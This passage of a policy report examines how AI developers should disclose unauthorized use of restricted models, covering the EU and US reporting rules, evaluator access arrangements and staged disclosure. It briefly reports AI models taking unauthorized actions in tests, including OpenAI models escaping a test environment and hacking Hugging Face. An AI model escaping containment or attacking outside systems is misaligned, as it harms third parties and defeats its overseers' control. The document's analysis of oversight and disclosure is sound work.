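Anthropic then withdrew its July conclusion, conceding that the models' own statements were not enough evidence for it. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased and that they acted recklessly. The July explanation had fitted Opus 4.7 especially badly, because that model had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise.

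Anthropic attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. But it could have disclosed them just as quickly in July by reporting what the models did and saying that it did not yet know why. It did correct the claim after 41 days, far sooner than Microsoft had.

### Who can check a developer's finding?

Victims may try to check a company's account themselves, but they often depend on the company for the records. Microsoft first told the US Commerce Department that Storm-0558 had accessed the department's data on 21 June 2023, but logs Microsoft provided later showed access from 6 June. The department also asked for the internal logs behind Microsoft's account and received only part of what it wanted. The Cyber Safety Review Board said this had kept the department from making a complete assessment.

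In the August letter, Casar asked Anthropic to publish its logs and to say whether it thought it had found every unauthorized action by its models, and on what basis. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had still not said whether the three incidents were the only ones. A week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth. It said only that it had discovered this incident in August, so it is unclear whether Anthropic knew about it when answering the first letter on 24 August.

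Casar also objected that, without the logs, nobody outside Anthropic could test its assurance that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incidents. The objection is fair, but a letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force, unlike a committee's subpoena.

In September, Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can check its interpretation of that case. Logs of unauthorized access to a restricted model would be harder to publish because they could contain a partner's source code, or prompts that show others how to misuse the model.

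An outside examiner can read such material without publishing it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as the reason for granting "employee-like access" to a team from METR, which publishes its own results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto those results. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

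METR's first reports under this arrangement show how much evidence a company can redact. They concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not unauthorized access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose this and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

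METR has also disagreed with Anthropic publicly, which is good evidence that it can speak freely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see, and METR depends on access that companies can refuse.

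OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but thought it broke Altman's promise.

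Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The requirement to involve OpenAI would matter in an investigation of unauthorized access, because an engineer who noticed a missing permission check might not want her employer to know she had told anyone.

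Transluce's terms include some useful protections. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will publicly report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask for redactions, but the complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work in public. With that right, an examiner could at least tell readers that it never saw a vendor's login records.

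Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Discord group claimed to have reached other unreleased Anthropic models as well as Mythos Preview. An examiner working under Transluce's terms who confirmed a claim like that could tell the committee, but might not be able to tell the public.

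## When must unauthorized access be disclosed, and when should it be?

A developer could confirm that outsiders had used a restricted model for two weeks and still have no legal duty to tell anyone. The AI safety laws that US states have passed since 2025 concern serious harm, dangerous model behavior, and access to model files. Europe's privacy and security rules and the US rule for listed companies apply to unauthorized use of a model only in some circumstances. The developer therefore often has to decide for itself whether and when to disclose the access.

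### The reporting duties

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report the same types of incidents. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as finalized in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, according to BillTrack50.

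All three define a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers in its files that determine its answers), or their modification or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds;
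- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* lists the harms that make an incident serious: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also accept fixed reporting deadlines.

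Three other rules are not specific to AI. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data in the EU, and the NIS2 directive covers the security of important services there. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added in 2023, applies to companies listed in the United States.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Is the report public? |
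|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York RAISE Act (not yet in force) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (not yet in force) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | No |
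| EU AI Act | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| EU code of practice, for signatories | Serious incident involving the model, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm | The same | No |
| GDPR | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness | Data protection authority, plus the people affected if the risk to them is high | No |
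| NIS2 | Significant incident at a company it covers | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | National cybersecurity authority or response team | No, though the authority may inform the public |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | Four business days after the company decides it is material | SEC | Yes |

The three state laws also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

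Only the Form 8-K is itself public. The states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Officials will instead give legislators and governors anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and no later than 2029 in Illinois.

### How the rules apply to one case

Suppose outsiders used a hosted restricted model for two weeks with a partner's stolen key. They took no model files, and nobody knows of any harm.

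| Rule | Must the developer report? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The three state laws | No | The access did not involve model files, injury or catastrophic harm |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | No serious harm is known |
| EU code of practice | Unclear, but probably not | The code does not define a "serious cybersecurity breach" |
| GDPR | Only if the outsiders also reached personal data | Using a model does not by itself expose anyone's data |
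| NIS2 | Unclear | The developer may not be covered, and the incident may not be "significant" |
| Form 8-K | Only if the developer is listed and the incident is material | Materiality depends on the effect on investors |

Under the state laws, the developer could argue that the outsiders never had access to the weights. Their prompts made the servers run calculations with the weights, but they saw only the answers. A court might disagree, but nobody died or was injured.

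Serious harm might not change the result. If the outsiders had used the model in a cyberattack that did $2 billion in damage, the definition of catastrophic risk would cover the attack only if the model carried it out with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack that people directed step by step might not count.

California's reporting duty covers unauthorized access to a model's weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. Property damage from such access appears in a separate definition, in the part of the law that protects whistleblowers. Press summaries can make the duty look wider. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), for example, described it as covering unauthorized access to a model that leads to injuries or damages.

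All three state laws still prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If restricting access is one of the developer's safeguards against catastrophic risk, a knowingly false claim that no outsider had used the model could break that rule, although silence would not. The laws also require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. A developer that promised in its framework to report unauthorized access could therefore face a penalty for failing to do so, up to $1 million per violation in California.

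The EU code is harder to apply. It sets a five-day deadline when a model's involvement "led to" a serious cybersecurity breach, and gives cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights as examples. In this case, the security failure led to use of the model, rather than the reverse. The code defines exfiltration as access to, or transfer of, weights or "associated assets" from their secure storage, which does not seem to cover ordinary prompts. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, which explains the duty in the AI Act, likewise describes incidents caused by the development or use of a model.

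A link to an attack would change the answer under the code. If the stored prompts contained attack code that later appeared in a break-in at a hospital, the developer would have to report within five days of suspecting "with reasonable likelihood" that its model had contributed, or within two days if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Without such a link, the two weeks of access might be a "near miss", which the code defines as a case where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories report data on near misses only as background to an actual serious incident.

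NIS2 does not list AI developers, but it covers cloud computing providers, and a company that offers a model over the internet may count as one. The incident would then be significant if it had caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others. Because potential harm counts, NIS2 may be the best basis for requiring a report in this case. But access to a dangerous model does not always lead to dangerous use, and using it to build simple websites for two weeks would fit this definition poorly.

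The GDPR would apply if the stolen key also gave access to saved conversations or files about identifiable people. It might also apply to the theft of the key itself, if the key was an individual's login and the thief got it by breaking into a system that held personal data. In that case the partner, rather than the developer, might have to report.

Item 1.05 does not apply to a private company. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list their shares in September, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Once listed, a developer would have to assess whether a reasonable investor would consider the access important. A few hundred requests would barely affect the developer's revenue or costs, but news that outsiders had defeated the main safeguard on its most dangerous model could affect sales and regulation. A listed partner would have to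 make its own assessment.

### When the clock starts

A disclosure deadline may start when an organization suspects unauthorized access, becomes aware of it, formally determines that it occurred, or finds that the incident is important. The choice of starting point can matter more than the number of hours allowed.

Here is an invented example of an incident serious enough for every rule to apply. On day 0, a journalist sends the developer a vague tip. On day 3, the developer finds requests that look like an intruder's. On day 10, the partner confirms that none of its staff sent them. On day 25, the developer decides that the incident is material to investors.

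| Rule | Event that starts the clock | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning | Awareness, day 3 | Day 4 |
| New York and Illinois | Reasonable belief, day 3 | Day 6 |
| EU code, for a cybersecurity breach | Suspicion with reasonable likelihood, day 3 | Day 8 |
| GDPR | Awareness, day 3 or day 10 | Day 6 or day 13 |
| California | Discovery, day 3 or day 10 | Day 18 or day 25 |
| Form 8-K | Finding of materiality, day 25 | Day 29, or day 31 if a weekend intervenes |

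The tip alone does not require the developer to disclose anything. If the developer waited until day 20 to open its logs and found the same requests, the New York deadline would move from day 6 to day 23. A more detailed tip, such as one with a challenge string that the developer had matched in its logs, could support a reasonable belief immediately.

New York's legislators closed a loophole that could have let developers postpone disclosure by not concluding that an incident had occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul's memo, issued when she signed the original act in December 2025, described a deadline of 72 hours after the developer determined that an incident had occurred. Under the amended act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate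 Bill 8828*, the deadline also runs from when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one occurred. The SEC addresses the same problem by requiring companies to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it.

Those rules limit how long a developer can hesitate over evidence it already has, but they don't require it to look for evidence. After Anthropic's review uncovered a January incident only in August, The Next Web observed that every reporting duty begins when a company knows, and that knowing is expensive. Some duties begin earlier, at reasonable belief or suspicion, but developers still have an incentive not to search. If a search costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding an incident whose disclosure would cost the developer $10 million in business, searching costs it $3 million on average. If it never searches,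 it has nothing to report. The reporting deadline gives it no reason to search, though it may have other reasons, such as stopping a thief from running up bills.

Starting the reporting deadline at the first suspicion would instead send regulators many false alarms. In an earlier example, about 200 of a detector's 209 flags were false, and a regulator that received all 209 would learn little. A better rule would give the developer a short period to review a credible tip, require it to keep a record of the review, and start the reporting deadline when that period ended. The rule could also require developers to monitor restricted models for misuse, so that failing to monitor would itself be a violation.

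### Proposals to change the rules

Most of the proposals made in 2026 followed incidents in which models broke into other organisations' systems. In July, two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reported that the incident did not trigger California's law. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such hacks.

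On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Politico reported that it was unclear whether the state could make the changes before its legislative session ended.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (9 September 2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules with two kinds of disclosure. The first is prompt written notice to the affected organisations when a model in development or testing gets around their security and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or information. The second is reports to the federal government about other serious AI incidents, though Lehane said OpenAI was still working out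 which incidents to include and what the reports should contain.

The first kind would not cover the stolen-key case, in which people used the model without approval but the model did not break into anything. The second might, depending on the definition. A federal rule that copied the states' list would also leave this case out.

In Quiroz-Gutierrez's report for Fortune, Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said OpenAI's August proposals would put more costs on smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition, though he added that the protections might be necessary. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* made a similar objection, noting that well-resourced labs already do everything on OpenAI's list. Both objections are reasonable when applied to compulsory monitoring, which takes staff and computing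 power. They apply much less to a duty to report what a developer already knows, since writing to a victim costs very little.

Congress has had to request details by letter. In a follow-up letter to OpenAI about the July incident, the Office of Representative Casar noted that the company's reply did not name any law enforcement or government agency it had informed. The Next Web (2026) contrasted this with Europe, where the law already requires serious incidents to be reported. It also described the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary order a model shut down after certain incidents. The bill was still in committee in early September.

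The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would give companies 96 hours instead of 72 to report a personal data breach to the authority, and would require a report only when the risk to people was high.

None of these proposals clearly requires a report when outsiders use a restricted model and cause no known harm. New York could require such reports without a new statute, because the RAISE Act lets its oversight office consider additional reporting requirements. Confidential reports, due within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that such access had occurred, would show officials whether it was rare or common. The office could exempt minor cases, such as a login lent to a colleague on the same approved team.

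### OpenAI's silence about an intrusion in 2023

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. The New York Times revealed the intrusion on 4 July 2024, citing two people familiar with it.

OpenAI's executives told employees about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They decided against a public announcement because the hacker had not taken information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the intrusion a threat to national security. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

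The first is a good reason not to warn customers, since they had nothing to protect themselves from. The second is much weaker because it depends on an attribution for which OpenAI published no evidence. The FBI could have checked whether the hacker had foreign ties using sources that a company does not have, and OpenAI could have told the FBI without making a public announcement.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a programme manager at OpenAI, later sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. The company said his security concerns had not led to the dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security.

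Today's state laws would not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion either, because it exposed forum messages rather than model weights and hurt nobody. Fifteen months passed between the staff meeting and the article. During that time, other AI companies could not learn from the intrusion, and the public had no reason to ask OpenAI about it.

### Early or late?

The best argument for early disclosure is that other people may need to act. A partner can replace its keys and save its logs only if it knows there is a problem. If outsiders used the partner's account on days 1 to 14 and its audit log keeps entries for 30 days, a warning on day 20 lets the partner save the entries for the whole period. By day 40, only entries from about the last four days of that use are left. Other developers that use the same vendor may also want to check their own records.

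Early disclosure also protects the developer's credibility. When Bloomberg reported the alleged access to Mythos Preview, two weeks after it supposedly began, Anthropic had to respond to someone else's account. A developer that discloses first can describe the evidence accurately and is less likely to seem to have hidden something.

The risk of error is a reason to say less at first, but not necessarily to say nothing. Microsoft had to correct what it had said about the cause of Storm-0558, and Anthropic had to do the same for the July test incidents. A first notice can leave the cause open.

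An announcement can also alert the intruder, so the developer should save its logs and revoke the related keys first. That justifies a delay of hours or perhaps a few days. A longer delay may be reasonable if the police ask for it. The SEC rule lets a listed company postpone its filing if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

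Too much detail in a public disclosure could help other intruders. If outsiders got in by guessing a model's address, the developer should not publish the naming pattern until it has checked that guessing no longer works. In the meantime, it can tell other developers about the method privately.

Naming a vendor early can hurt people who did nothing wrong. If one employee of a 40-person vendor lent out a login, publishing the vendor's name puts all 40 under suspicion, and the company may lose other customers. The public rarely needs the name to protect itself. Anyone who does need it, such as another developer that uses the vendor, can get it privately.

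Companies may also worry that a report will count as a confession. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The law firm cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

Most of these conflicts are easier to resolve if the developer tells different people at different times. In the case of the stolen key, it should phone the partner on the day it becomes suspicious. It should confidentially inform a suitable authority within about three days of reasonably believing that access occurred, even though no law clearly requires this. Once it has confirmed the access and closed the route, it should tell the public, normally within about a week. Anthropic published its first three test incidents a week after beginning its review, so a large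 developer can move that fast.

A developer should disclose even harmless access by unapproved people, because it asked the public to accept that the model was safe to offer on the basis that only approved people could use it. Officials and customers need to know when that protection fails, especially if the developer plans to give more organisations access. For minor cases, a regular count would be enough, since announcing every borrowed login separately would make the serious cases harder to notice.

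### What to say at each stage

The EU code is a useful model for staged disclosure. Signatories send an initial report, update it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence of its role, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The root cause analysis can come later, but the company must record when information is missing.

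The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The three state laws require much less. On their reporting forms, developers give the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved their internal use of a model. A single date would not show that access lasted two weeks.

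For unauthorized access, the public statements could contain the following:

| Question | First notice | Update | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it happen? | Whether the access is alleged, suspected or confirmed | Any change in that status, with the reason | The finding and how certain it is |
| How far did it go? | The known minimum and possible maximum | A narrower range, and the records still to search | The records searched, the gaps in them, and an estimate of what the search missed |
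| What did the outsiders do? | Only what someone has established from the prompts | The kinds of requests found so far | What they asked for, and how much of the text survived |
| How did they get in? | Whether the developer has closed the route | Explanations under investigation, labelled as unproven | The cause and the evidence for it, or a statement that it is unknown |
| Who was responsible? | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | A name only if the evidence is strong enough for a public accusation |
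| What should others do? | Which keys to replace and which logs to save | Any new steps | Lasting changes to contracts, permissions or logging |

In the case of the stolen key, the first notice could be as short as this invented example:

> Between 3 and 16 May, someone without approval used a partner's key to send at least 60 requests to our restricted model. We revoked the key on 17 May and have informed the partner. We have found no sign that anyone copied the model's files. We do not yet know who sent the requests or whether they used other keys, and we have read only some of the prompts. Partners should save their access logs from 1 April onwards. We will publish an update by 7 June.

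The developer doesn't describe the access as "limited" or "contained" in the notice, because it cannot know that until it has checked the other keys. The notice gives the date of the next update so that readers can tell if the developer stops reporting.

An update should identify any corrections to the original notice. If that notice reported 60 requests and the developer later finds 900, the update should give both numbers and explain why they differ, for example because the first search covered only one cloud platform. If the developer quietly edited the original notice instead, partners who had already read it would keep relying on the wrong figure.

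The developer should publish the final report even if the allegation turns out to be false. If the records are too incomplete to establish whether the access happened, the developer should say so and list what is missing. It should also keep the evidence behind the report long after the original logs would have expired. Signatories to the EU code must keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years.
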